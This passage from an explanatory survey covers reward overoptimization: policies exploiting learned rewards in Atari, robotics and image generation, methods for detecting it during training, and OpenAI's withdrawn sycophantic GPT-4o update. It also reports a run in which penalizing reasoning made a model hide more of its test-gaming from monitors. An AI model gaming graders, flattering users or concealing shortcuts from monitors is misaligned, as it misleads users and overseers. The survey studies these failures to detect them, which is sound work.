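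A stronger judge still reduced the loss in quality. When the panel rated overall quality without the rubric, it scored the medical policy 2.26 points below the starting model after training with the weak judge and 0.95 points below after training with the strong one. In science, the losses were 1.65 and 0.31 points.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces part of the problem to the formula that adds up the criteria. The paper describes a 4-billion-parameter policy trained on medical rubrics. A language model graded the policy's HealthBench answers for coverage of each question's detailed criteria and for appropriateness under separate physician-written criteria that the policy had not trained on.

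| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of the criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with responses 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only if a whole group is met | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |

The weighted sum lets a policy make up for missing the most important decision by collecting easier points, as in the fever example. When the researchers edited the starting model's responses, naming an extra item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. Changing how the criteria were combined recovered up to 38 percent of the lost appropriateness, and shortening responses recovered almost none. Most of the loss remained, so the weighted sum cannot be the only cause.

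The effect also depends on the task. After training on the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Judges without a rubric are not neutral either. When two of them compared the science policy with its starting model, one preferred the starting model in 1 percent of pairs and the other in 90 percent.

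## Does it happen in games, robotics and image generation?

Researchers saw overoptimization in Atari games and simulated robots years before anyone measured it in language models. It is also common in image generators trained against scores for beauty or human preference. The evidence is stronger for games, where the game's score is an exact gold reward, as in mathematics, than for image generators, where researchers usually have to use one scoring model to check another.

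### Learning to play from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained policies to play Atari games and control simulated robots without giving them the true reward. People watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A reward model learned to assign a reward to each moment of a clip, so that the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to the total rewards of two clips, predicted which one people would pick. The researchers trained the policy with RL on the predicted rewards while people kept comparing new clips of its behavior.

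In some of Christiano and colleagues' experiments, a program replaced the human labelers and always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400 of the program's labels, their robot policies did slightly better than policies trained on the true reward. They suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also credited behavior that usually comes just before success. Gao and colleagues later also used a program to replace human labelers, with a gold model in place of the game's score.

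Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting every comparison at the start of training, and the results were poor. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. A program had supplied the labels, so human error can't explain this. They attribute it to the policy meeting different situations as it trained, when the reward model had captured only part of the true reward.

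OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same project, explains that the robotic hand mentioned earlier fooled its judges by moving between the object and the camera. More feedback of the same kind would not have fixed this. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

### Freezing the reward model

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) plotted the learned reward against the true game score. They first trained each policy on recordings of an expert playing, then trained it for 50 million steps while a program supplied up to 6,800 comparisons between clips. The compared clips covered at most 340,000 steps, less than 1 percent of the policy's play. The researchers then froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained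 a new policy against it from scratch.

The frozen reward model did not do significantly better than one updated during training in any of the nine games, even though a finished reward model should make a game easier to learn. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the new policy found behavior that the reward model overrated, and the predicted reward rose while the game score fell sharply. When the reward model kept learning, Ibarz and colleagues saw only temporary drops in score, because judges could mark down an exploit once it appeared in the clips.

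They trace some of the loopholes to timing. A comparison of two clips constrains only each clip's total reward. Suppose collecting a key is worth 1 point and the policy takes a full 25-step clip to reach it. A reward model that gives 0.04 points for every step near the key predicts the labels as well as one that gives 1 point for collecting it. A policy that stays near the key for 1,000 steps then earns 40 points without picking it up. One labeled clip of this behavior would be evidence against the reward model, but a frozen model isn't trained on new clips.

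McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2023) found in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that learned rewards can also fail to train a new policy in simulated control tasks. They call this relearning failure.

### How much of the later curve was visible

Besides the fall in gold reward, the Atari experiments contained early versions of several later findings.

A reward model's loss is a poor guide to how well a policy trained on it will do. In the racing game Enduro, the loss was more than four times the lowest value it could have reached, which looked like the worst fit of the nine games. The reward model had failed to separate clips whose scores differed by a point or so, but it had learned to recognize important events such as crashes, and the policy became better than the expert.

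The human judges made mistakes on 5 to 10 percent of comparisons. When Ibarz and colleagues added mistakes at those rates to the program's labels, performance barely dropped in most games but dropped sharply in Montezuma's Revenge. Even a correct label doesn't record how much better the preferred clip is. A clip worth 10 points gets the same label against one worth 11 as against one worth 100. This is partly why the policy in Seaquest never learned to surface with the divers it was meant to rescue, since the reward model didn't reflect how much more that earns than shooting enemies.

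People's preferences could also differ from the game score. In Montezuma's Revenge, the judges punished deaths, which the game does not, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the policy sometimes benefited from dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. The game score is therefore an exact gold reward only for scoring. If the judges really wanted a player who stays alive, it is the wrong measure.

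Tien, He and colleagues studied the causes more systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). They found that a learned reward was more likely to rely on the wrong features when irrelevant features correlated with success, when preferences were noisy, or when the reward model had only partial information about the situation. Optimizing such a reward generally pushed the policy into situations unlike the reward model's training data, where the learned reward was high but the true reward was low.

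The early work lacked a common scale. Ibarz and colleagues plotted their curves against training time, showed one run per game, and used reward models with arbitrary units. As a result, nobody could fit a formula like those of Gao and colleagues to these curves, or tell from them whether a larger reward model would have moved the peak.

### Training an image generator on a score

Most current image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps. At each step, a neural network takes the noisy image and the prompt and outputs the average of a normal distribution, from which the program draws a slightly cleaner image. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) divides the methods for optimizing these models into two families.

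The best-known method in the family that uses RL, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), treats each denoising step as an action. The reward model scores the finished image, and PPO makes the steps that led to high-scoring images more likely. DDPO needs only the score, so any program can supply the reward.

The other family, which includes direct reward fine-tuning (DRaFT), passes gradients through the reward model. Because the reward model is a neural network, the training algorithm can calculate how its score would change with each pixel, then pass that gradient back through the denoising steps to the generator's weights. This takes far fewer updates than RL but becomes unstable over long chains of steps, so developers usually pass gradients through only the last few.

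The KL divergence is easy to calculate for a diffusion model. The optimized model and the reference model use the same spread σ at a given step, so that step adds

|μ − μ₀|² / 2σ² nats,

where μ and μ₀ are the averages that the two networks output. Adding up the steps gives the divergence for the whole process, which is at least as large as the divergence between the finished images. Even so, the studies below report their results against the proxy reward or training time, so one can't compare the positions of their peaks with those for text.

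### Lost content and lost variety

Kang and colleagues name two symptoms of overoptimization in image generation. In semantic collapse, the images stop matching the prompt. In diversity collapse, the generator makes nearly the same image every time.

In *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) optimized Stable Diffusion v1.5 on 40 simple animal prompts, with an aesthetic predictor as the proxy reward. They used ImageReward, a scorer trained on human preferences between images for the same prompt, as a stand-in for gold reward. They measured variety with LPIPS, which compares pairs of images by how much a neural network's activations differ. The table gives averages over three runs.

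| Method | Aesthetic score (proxy) | ImageReward | Variety (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| TDPO, an RL method designed to reduce overoptimization | 6.78 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| Lee and colleagues' method | 8.04 | 0.95 | 0.53 |

The figures for DDPO and DRaFT come from the last versions saved before what Lee and colleagues considered overoptimization, but ImageReward had already fallen by more than two thirds. The loss of variety is the more reliable result, because ImageReward differed so much between runs, with a standard deviation of 1.01 for DDPO, that its average is a poor guide to a typical run.

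This happens partly because the aesthetic predictor scores the image without using the prompt. A generator asked for a horse can produce an attractive sunset and not be penalized for the mismatch. A rubric that omits a criterion has the same gap.

The last row shows that an image can get a high aesthetic score and still keep its content. Lee and colleagues' method searches for high-scoring images, then trains the generator to produce all of them instead of only a few. In Gao and colleagues' text experiments, best-of-n and RL gave similar gold rewards at the same proxy reward. Here, the gold reward at a given proxy reward depended heavily on the method, though the test was narrow, with only 40 animal prompts.

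Another experiment by Kang and colleagues shows how much the result depends on the choice of gold reward. Each method could query the aesthetic predictor only a limited number of times. Two methods used its scores to train a substitute reward model, then optimized the generator against the substitute with a KL penalty. The aesthetic predictor therefore served as the gold reward, and it scored the two generators about equally, at 7.80 and 7.87. ImageReward scored them −1.69 and 1.14. Judged by the gold reward alone, both generators would have looked equally successful, although one had stopped following its prompts.

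### Checking one scorer with another

Other scorers can reveal that a generator has exploited one scorer only if their weaknesses differ, and some of their weaknesses do. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists a color bias for each of three popular scorers. *DiT-Reward* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports how often each scorer agrees with people about which of two images is better. The figures below are for HPDv3, a benchmark with images from relatively recent generators.

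| Scorer | Agreement with people | Known bias |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 65.3% | Reddish tones |
| PickScore | 65.6% | Purple images |
| ImageReward | 58.6% | Overexposed areas |
| Aesthetic predictor | 59.9% | – |

If a generator learns to raise its HPSv2 score by tinting every image red, there is no reason to expect its PickScore to rise too. But Shen and colleagues also note that these scorers tend to give higher scores to smooth images with little detail. A generator that smooths everything could raise all of its scores.

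Another reason for caution is that ImageReward, the gold standard for a generator trained on the aesthetic predictor, agreed with people slightly less often than that predictor did on these images. In the text experiments, the gold model was normally much larger and more accurate than the proxy. ImageReward can still detect lost content because it was trained to take the prompt into account. Human judgments are also an imperfect reference, since annotators agreed with one another on only 59.7 and 65.7 percent of comparisons in two of the datasets behind these scorers.

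Lee and colleagues separated the reward from the evaluator more cleanly in another test, where they optimized DNA sequences for a predicted ability to switch genes on. They trained two predictors on separate parts of a set of laboratory measurements and used one as the reward and the other for evaluation. Errors specific to the reward model's data therefore can't carry over to the evaluator, although two networks of the same kind may still make the same mistakes.

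### Two reward models, one stage of training

Yang and colleagues used stronger outside judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They optimized Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with RL against two reward models separately. HPSv3 builds on a vision-language model, while DiT-Reward builds on the same image generator as the policy. Both had learned from the same preference data, and their accuracy differed by at most 1.6 percentage points on four benchmarks. Every 60 steps, the judges graded images for 2,048 prompts on a scale from 1 to 10.

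With DiT-Reward, the proxy reward climbed steadily from −0.94 to 5.06, while the outside judges' scores peaked and then fell, as happens with text. Judging by eye, Yang and colleagues found that obvious exploitation appeared near step 1,020 in both runs. Faces and objects became rigid and turned to face the viewer, and invented details accumulated.

The timing is weak evidence that the two reward models are equally robust, because both runs used the same algorithm, settings and KL penalty, and the pace of optimization may have determined the timing. Both judges scored the DiT-Reward policy higher than the HPSv3 policy, averaged over 18 points in training. GPT-5 gave the DiT-Reward policy 7.41 and the HPSv3 policy 7.18, which is below the starting model's 7.29. Gemini 3 Flash gave them 7.02 and 6.61, both above the starting model's 6.53.

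The two policies also exploited their reward models differently. The HPSv3 policy exaggerated saturation and contrast, sometimes producing implausible colors and shapes. The DiT-Reward policy preserved the overall structure of its images better, but it produced muted colors and unrequested faces, and it followed the prompt less closely late in training. Reward models trained on the same preference data can therefore have different weaknesses if they are built on different base models.

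### When people look at the pictures

Shen and colleagues optimized FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, against HPSv2.1 with several methods. Ten trained annotators and three experts then rated images for 500 prompts, with five people judging each one. The table shows the share of images rated excellent overall, next to the reward and two other scores. Among these methods, ReFL passes gradients through the reward model much as DRaFT does, and DanceGRPO uses RL.

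| Method | HPSv2.1 (proxy) | PickScore | ImageReward | Rated excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.289 | 22.67 | 1.115 | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 22.98 | 1.195 | 3.1% |
| DRaFT | 0.296 | 22.93 | 1.178 | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 22.80 | 1.218 | 3.7% |
| Shen and colleagues' method | 0.289 | 23.04 | 1.118 | 29.4% |

ReFL, DRaFT and DanceGRPO all raised the proxy reward, and the images also scored higher on the rival scorers, but people rated fewer of them excellent. A study with only rival scorers would have reported an improvement. With about 2,500 ratings per model, the drop in excellent ratings under ReFL is unlikely to be chance, but the drop under DRaFT could easily be. Measurements at the start and end of training can't show whether the images got better before they got worse.

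Shen and colleagues trace much of the damage to the last denoising steps, which set color and texture. When they trained only on those steps, annotators marked more of the images as oversaturated, too smooth or short of detail. Kang and colleagues found that giving the early steps as much weight as the late ones eventually raised the aesthetic score but sharply lowered variety and faithfulness to the prompt. These seemingly opposite results can both be right, because the early steps set the layout and the two groups measured different kinds of harm. Their methods also differ. Kang and colleagues have to estimate the finished image from a very noisy one, and that estimate is poor in the early steps, whereas Shen and colleagues add the noise themselves and can remove it almost exactly.

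The method in the last row scores each image twice with HPSv2.1, once with a phrase for a desired quality such as realism added to the prompt and once with a phrase for an unwanted one. The reward is the first score minus the second, so any bias that affects both equally cancels out. People rated the trained model's images excellent more than five times as often as the starting model's, but the ImageReward score barely changed and the HPSv2.1 score was the same for both models.

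## Can it be detected during training without gold labels?

The proxy reward that developers log during training does not show when the gold reward peaks. In the four main runs of *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the training judge's reward was highest at the final checkpoint or one evaluation earlier, even under the weak judge, where the panel's reward had already begun to fall. To set a stopping rule without gold labels, developers need another signal that changes direction close to the gold reward's peak. A signal that only grows can warn them, but they still have to decide how much growth is too much.

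### A limit on distance

Developers can fix a KL budget before training and stop when the policy reaches it. This takes no labels and almost no extra compute. But the best budget depends on the reward model and, according to Aouad and colleagues' theory, on the amount of preference data.

The RL formula can be used to estimate how much gold reward is lost by choosing the wrong KL budget. With the invented coefficients used earlier, the peak lies at 20 nats. Stopping there leaves the gold reward 18 percent below its maximum if β is really 0.5 instead of 0.4, and 5 percent below if β is really 0.35. Even a rough budget can prevent serious damage, though it will seldom match the peak.

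A KL penalty is just as hard to set in advance. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, a single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to prevent a decline, and that weight greatly reduced the gold reward achieved. In a similar simulation with a larger reward model, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *InfoRM* that weights above 0.001 already hurt the final policy.

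### Disagreement within an ensemble

When a policy exploits one reward model's mistakes, other reward models may not share them. Coste and colleagues measured disagreement among their five reward models as the variance of the scores for a response. During RL against the average score, this variance almost tripled with clean labels. With noisy labels, it started much higher and grew about 2.5-fold.

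This is weak evidence that the variance could serve as an alarm. Coste and colleagues used it as a penalty in the reward, so they set no threshold for it and didn't compare when it rose with when gold reward peaked. Label noise changes the variance's starting level, so a threshold that suits one ensemble may not suit another. The variance also can't reveal an error that all the models share, because it stays the same if all five overrate a response by 2 points. Shared errors may be why Choudhury's ensemble of process reward models gave no warning.

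### A second scorer

The most direct substitute for gold labels is a reward model, judge or benchmark that is not used in training. HealthBench worked well for this in both of Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, where its score peaked within 50 to 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. But the same exploits can also fool a second scorer, as they fooled GPT-4.1 in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

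*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used simulated training curves to test a rule that stops a run when its held-out score falls at two evaluations in a row and keeps the best earlier checkpoint. In 60 percent of the simulated RL runs, quality peaked between 55 and 75 percent of the way through and then declined. In the rest, it kept rising.

| Rule | Declining runs stopped | Improving runs stopped |
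|---|---|---|
| Stop halfway through | 100% | 64.5% |
| Stop when the training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Stop when the held-out score falls twice in a row | 99.3% | 1.5% |

The training loss was a poor guide because it leveled off at about the same point in both kinds of run.

The held-out rule did so well partly because every healthy run in the simulation kept improving. Real runs often plateau. If a run's quality is flat and each evaluation adds independent noise, the chance of seeing two straight falls at least once in six evaluations is about 52 percent. Stopping a run that has leveled off does little harm, but the rule can also stop a run that is still improving by less than the noise.

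### Outliers inside the reward model

*InfoRM* takes its signal from a reward model's internal representation of each response. The model compresses the response to a short vector, of 128 numbers in the best version, and calculates the score from the vector alone. The training loss penalizes the amount of information in the vector, which encourages the model to keep only what helps predict people's preferences.

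Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 flag overoptimized responses, which it identified by excessive caution, departures from what the user wanted, and repetitive text. Most of these responses had vectors far from those of the starting policy's responses. The Cluster Separation Index measures this in three steps:

1. Group the current policy's responses into clusters according to their vectors.
2. For each cluster, find the distance from its center to the nearest response from the starting policy.
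3. Multiply each distance by the number of responses in the cluster, and add up the results.

Suppose 100 responses form one cluster at a distance of 0.1, which gives an index of 10. If ten of them move to a separate cluster at a distance of 5, the index rises to 90 × 0.1 + 10 × 5, or 59.

For a policy trained against an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. On 16 datasets, such jumps coincided with outliers appearing. But those runs had no gold reward, so they don't show whether the jump comes before or after gold reward peaks. The method also requires this special kind of reward model, at least as a monitor, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's internal space were not reliably bad responses.

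Miao and colleagues' stopping rule divides the latest change in the index by the average of all earlier changes and halts training if the ratio exceeds 10. The rule catches a sudden jump but can miss steady growth. If the index doubled at every check, the rule would not trigger until the eleventh check, when the index would be about 2,000 times its initial value.

The index also has no natural scale, since it depends on how many responses go into it. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with the share of responses that are statistical outliers. The method measures each response vector's distance from the center of the starting policy's vectors, relative to how widely those vectors spread in each direction. If the starting policy's vectors are normally distributed, about 1 percent of them fall beyond the cutoff, which gives developers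 a baseline. Like KL divergence, though, this share is based on distance from the starting policy, and a response can be an outlier because it is better than anything that policy wrote.

### Response length

Growing response length is a common symptom of exploitation and can be measured without an extra model, but it also occurs in runs that are going well. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, responses became 4.1 times as long in medicine and 2.4 times as long in science with the weak judge, and 2.8 and 1.6 times as long with the strong judge. Any cutoff on length growth that would catch the weak-judge science run would also stop the strong-judge medical run, whose panel reward kept rising until near the end.

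### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues also derive a signal from the policy's own probabilities. In rubric-based training, the judge sees the rubric and the policy does not. The self-internalization gap measures how much seeing the rubric would change what the policy writes. At each checkpoint, the calculation has four steps:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten responses to each of 300 test prompts.
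2. Calculate the log-probability of each response under the policy with the rubric present, and divide by the number of tokens.
3. Do the same for the same responses and the same policy, but without the rubric.
4. Subtract the result of step 2 from that of step 3, and average over all the responses.

The gap is normally negative because the policy wrote the responses with the rubric in view. A gap of −0.3 means the rubric makes each token about 1.35 times as probable on average, and a gap of zero means the rubric makes no difference. With its sign flipped, the gap estimates the per-token KL divergence between the policy with the rubric and the policy without it.

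Useful training should teach the policy to satisfy the rubric without seeing it, which brings the gap between its behavior with and without the rubric closer to zero. The policy doesn't use tricks that only fool the judge when it has the rubric, so learning them should stop the gap from closing or widen it again.

The results fit this reasoning. In all four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. The timing is stronger evidence than the correlation, because two curves that both rise early and then level off correlate strongly even if they peak at different times. With the weak medical judge, the gap and the panel's reward peaked at the same step for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter policies, and the gap peaked 75 steps before the panel's reward for the 32-billion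 one.

Stopping at the gap's peak gave a panel reward at most 0.13 percent below that of the best checkpoint. Stopping at the training judge's peak gave a panel reward 0.45 to 1.81 percent below it. The gap was therefore the better guide, but there was little reward to lose in these runs.

The gap could close for the wrong reason if the responses written with the rubric got worse. Mahmoud and colleagues checked for this in both weak-judge runs. The panel's score for those responses stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science, well above its score for the policy's ordinary responses.

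The method needs a written rubric to put in the prompt, so it can't be used with a reward model that outputs only a number. It also can't detect what the rubric leaves out. In the strong-judge medical run, the gap kept closing until the end, although the panel, when judging without the rubric, preferred the starting model on most prompts.

### An agent that reads the log

Wang and colleagues built the Reward Hacking Detection Agent, a language model that looks for the exploit itself, using tools to sample responses from any training step, count phrases and run Python code. It has access to the prompts, responses, rubrics and proxy scores, but not to the bonus the researchers planted or the unbiased score. It compares early and late responses, forms a hypothesis about the exploit, then measures how common the exploit is at different steps to find when it began to spread.

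They tested the agent on the six runs in which the policy exploited a planted bias. They used the hidden scores to date the start of exploitation to when the proxy had diverged from the unbiased score and the rewarded feature had become common among top-scoring responses. The table compares the agent with Claude Opus working as a general coding agent and with a monitor that reads the policy's reasoning at fixed steps.

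| Task and rewarded feature | Exploitation began | Log-reading agent | Claude Opus | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following, certain words | 116 | 132 | 151 | 169 |
| Instruction following, format | 301 | 383 | 121 | 283 |
| Instruction following, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 470 | 332 |
| Medical conversation, blessings | 68 | 75 | 90 | No alert |
| Medical conversation, certain words | 91 | 86 | 110 | No alert |
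| Medical conversation, self-praise | 460 | 454 | 450 | No alert |

The agent was off by 20 steps on average, and Claude Opus by 46. The agent's largest error was on the format bias, where the start falls anywhere from step 301 to step 443 depending on which reasonable threshold is used. Reading a log cost about 5 cents.

These figures measure how well the agent dates an exploit after the fact, not how soon it would notice one. The agent had the complete log, including late responses in which the shortcut was obvious, which a detector working during training would not have. Wang and colleagues also did not report the agent's results on runs without exploitation, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. False alarms are a real risk. In the medical self-praise run, a coding agent using the smaller Claude Haiku attributed the exploit to growing response length and dated its start to step 158, which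 was 302 steps too early. Each run also had a single planted bias that left visible traces in the text, and subtler exploits may be harder to find.

### Stopping rules and warnings

Held-out scores and the self-internalization gap are the best candidates for a stopping rule because they are the only signals that have peaked close to a separately measured peak in quality in real training runs. Developers can identify the peak only after it has passed, so they need to save earlier checkpoints and return to the best one. A KL budget can serve as an outer limit. Growing disagreement, outliers, longer responses or an agent's report are better treated as reasons to have people compare a few checkpoints.

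A signal becomes less informative once training optimizes it. When Coste and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the ensemble's variance from the reward, the variance grew by only about 20 percent with noisy labels, instead of 2.5-fold. But without a KL penalty, some overoptimization remained, so low disagreement was no longer a sign that the gold reward was safe. Miao and colleagues likewise penalize outliers during RL, which lowers the outlier count even if the policy has found some other flaw. A policy rewarded for closing the self-internalization gap could do so by ignoring the rubric, since its responses would then be the same with or without the rubric.

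Using a signal only to choose a checkpoint is much safer, because the policy never trains on it. But selection pressure grows if developers also use the signal to compare training settings, as Miao and colleagues suggest doing with their indicators. Picking the best of 20 checkpoints from each of 500 runs, and then the best run, means choosing among 10,000 policies by the same score. Many will be nearly identical, but the top-scoring policy is still likely to be one whose score overstates its quality.

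## What do production models show, and can the curves be extrapolated to them?

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. OpenAI partly blames a change to the rewards used in training. The episode is good evidence that user approval can be a misleading training signal for a deployed system, but it doesn't show quality rising and then falling over a single training run, the pattern Gao and colleagues' formulas describe. Applying those formulas to production models requires several assumptions that nobody has tested at that scale.

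### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fuller of two accounts of a sycophantic model update. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before each conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

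During RL, OpenAI scores responses with several reward signals, which cover such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment is that these changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

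OpenAI's shorter account from earlier the same week, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The two explanations are compatible, because a thumbs-up records how someone felt about one answer and can't capture harm that builds up over many conversations.

An invented example shows how changes that look safe separately can fail together. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan, and the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.6 points above a flattering one. Two proposed changes each add 0.4 points to the flattering answer. If the reference policy gives both answers equally often and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.05, the exponential formula from Gans's example gives these results:

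| Reward | Lead of the honest answer | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal | 0.6 | Under 0.001% |
| Primary signal and one change | 0.2 | 1.8% |
| Primary signal and both changes | −0.2 | 98.2% |

A developer testing either change alone would see about one flattering answer in 56 and could easily miss it. OpenAI's usual process is vulnerable to this kind of failure because it tests many minor adjustments independently and then combines them. OpenAI evaluates the combined model before launch, but here that evaluation also missed the problem.

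### Why the reviews missed it

The offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed datasets, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on launches tracked sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give a new version to a small number of users, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt "slightly off", though they were more concerned about tone and style than sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive user tests and later called this the wrong decision.

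Those user tests were a weak check on the new reward because both used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's A/B metrics also include side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, training on the ratings increases flattery, and a test based on the same ratings counts the increase as an improvement. Dubois and colleagues' test with GPT-4 feedback had the same weakness.

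The testers' impressions were more independent of the reward, but they were hard to act on. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had found earlier updates slightly off when nothing was wrong, so we can't tell from this episode how reliable such impressions are. The company has since promised to block launches based on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good, and to add sycophancy tests to its launch process.

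### Was it overoptimization?

OpenAI refers to reward signals, never to reward models, and doesn't describe how it turned user ratings into a reward. It probably used a learned model to predict ratings, because RL has to score new responses that no user has rated.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, attributes the sycophancy to overtraining on short-term feedback and says that the new signal weakened other reward models. OpenAI attributes it to a change in the mix of signals and doesn't say that the run went on too long.

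The remedy depends on the diagnosis. If a run has gone past its peak, developers can return to an earlier checkpoint. If flattery earns a higher reward from the start, even mild optimization makes it more common. In the example with both changes, raising the penalty weight from 0.05 to 1 reduces the share of flattering answers from 98 to 55 percent, still above the reference policy's 50 percent.

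Neither account includes the proxy reward, the KL divergence or the quality of successive checkpoints, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether quality ever peaked. The update most resembles Wen and colleagues' experiments, because people's approval was the faulty measure in both. In those experiments, hurried judges approved of more answers even though the answers were no more correct.

### Gaming a grader is not always gaming a reward model

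Other developers have disclosed reward hacking during training, but these disclosures are relevant to the formulas only if the policy exploited a learned reward. NIST, the US standards agency, writes that developers have begun to encounter reward hacking as they use RL for complex tasks such as software development. On such tasks the grader can be a program that runs tests, and a policy can exploit a badly written test even when no reward model is involved.

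*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon tried to game its grading in rare cases during training. Here too, the grader could have been either a test program or a learned judge, so the report isn't evidence that Argon exploited a reward model.

Google's safety report also describes a small run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning (quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng 2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with hacking became 26 percent more frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If these measures track the same hacks, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled,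 from 11 to 46 for every 100 hacks at the start of training.

The absence of suspicious wording was a proxy for honest work here, and this proxy improved while the work got worse. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change in wording. The penalty may not have caused the extra hacking, because the main reward may have encouraged hacking all along. It is unclear from the quoted passage whether the main reward came from a program or a learned model.

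### Beyond the measured distances

Gao and colleagues measured best-of-n up to a KL divergence of about 10 nats, and other researchers have tracked RL policies past 200 nats. Developers of production models could calculate the KL divergence of their own runs, but without that figure an outsider can't tell where on the curve a model falls.

Even with the figure, the choice of formula matters much more at long distances than at short ones. The table compares the RL formula, using the invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.4, with a parabola in d that has the same peak. Curves of these two shapes fitted about equally well in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments with direct alignment algorithms.

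| KL divergence (nats) | RL formula | Parabola in d |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.68 | 1.60 |
| 20 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| 36 | 1.70 | 1.59 |
| 81 | 1.09 | −0.03 |
| 144 | 0.07 | −3.25 |

Up to 36 nats, the RL formula and the parabola differ by about 0.1, which a noisy experiment could miss. At 144 nats, the RL formula predicts a policy about as good as the reference policy, while the parabola predicts a much worse one. Data from the first 36 nats can't settle which prediction is right.

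### Larger models and changing rewards

Extrapolating to larger reward models is riskier still, because the position of the RL peak is very sensitive to β. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, β fell as reward models grew, up to the largest size tested, 3 billion parameters. As an invented example, β could be 0.40 at that size and fall by 0.05 with each tenfold increase, while α stays at 1. The predicted peak would then move from 20 nats at 3 billion parameters to 41 at 30 billion, 106 at 300 billion and 403 at 3 trillion.

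At 3 trillion parameters, the predicted peak gain would be about 5 standard deviations. If the reference policy's gold rewards were normally distributed, only about one in 4 million of its answers would be better than the average optimized answer. If β kept falling at this rate, it would eventually reach zero, and the formula would predict that quality never declines. These predictions come from extending a straight line, and no experiment supports them. Gui and colleagues' results give a reason to doubt them, because selecting answers with a 340-billion-parameter reward model lowered correctness on a programming task.

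The effect of policy size is also uncertain. Gao et al. and Raychev et al. got different answers about it, and neither group used a policy with more than 8 billion parameters, so their experiments provide little evidence about how far a much larger policy can safely be optimized against a proxy reward.

The formulas also assume one fixed reward model throughout, but in practice developers often replace it. Lambert's (2026) talk *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* describes modern post-training as many rounds in which a reward model or judge scores newly generated responses. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, each with new training of this kind.

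Fresh comparisons usually help, but Gao and colleagues' prediction of the gain assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. The GPT-4o update shows why this assumption can fail. When developers change the signals or their weights, they create a new proxy with its own α and β, and it can be worse than the old one. A curve measured for the old proxy is therefore of little use for catching problems with the new one.

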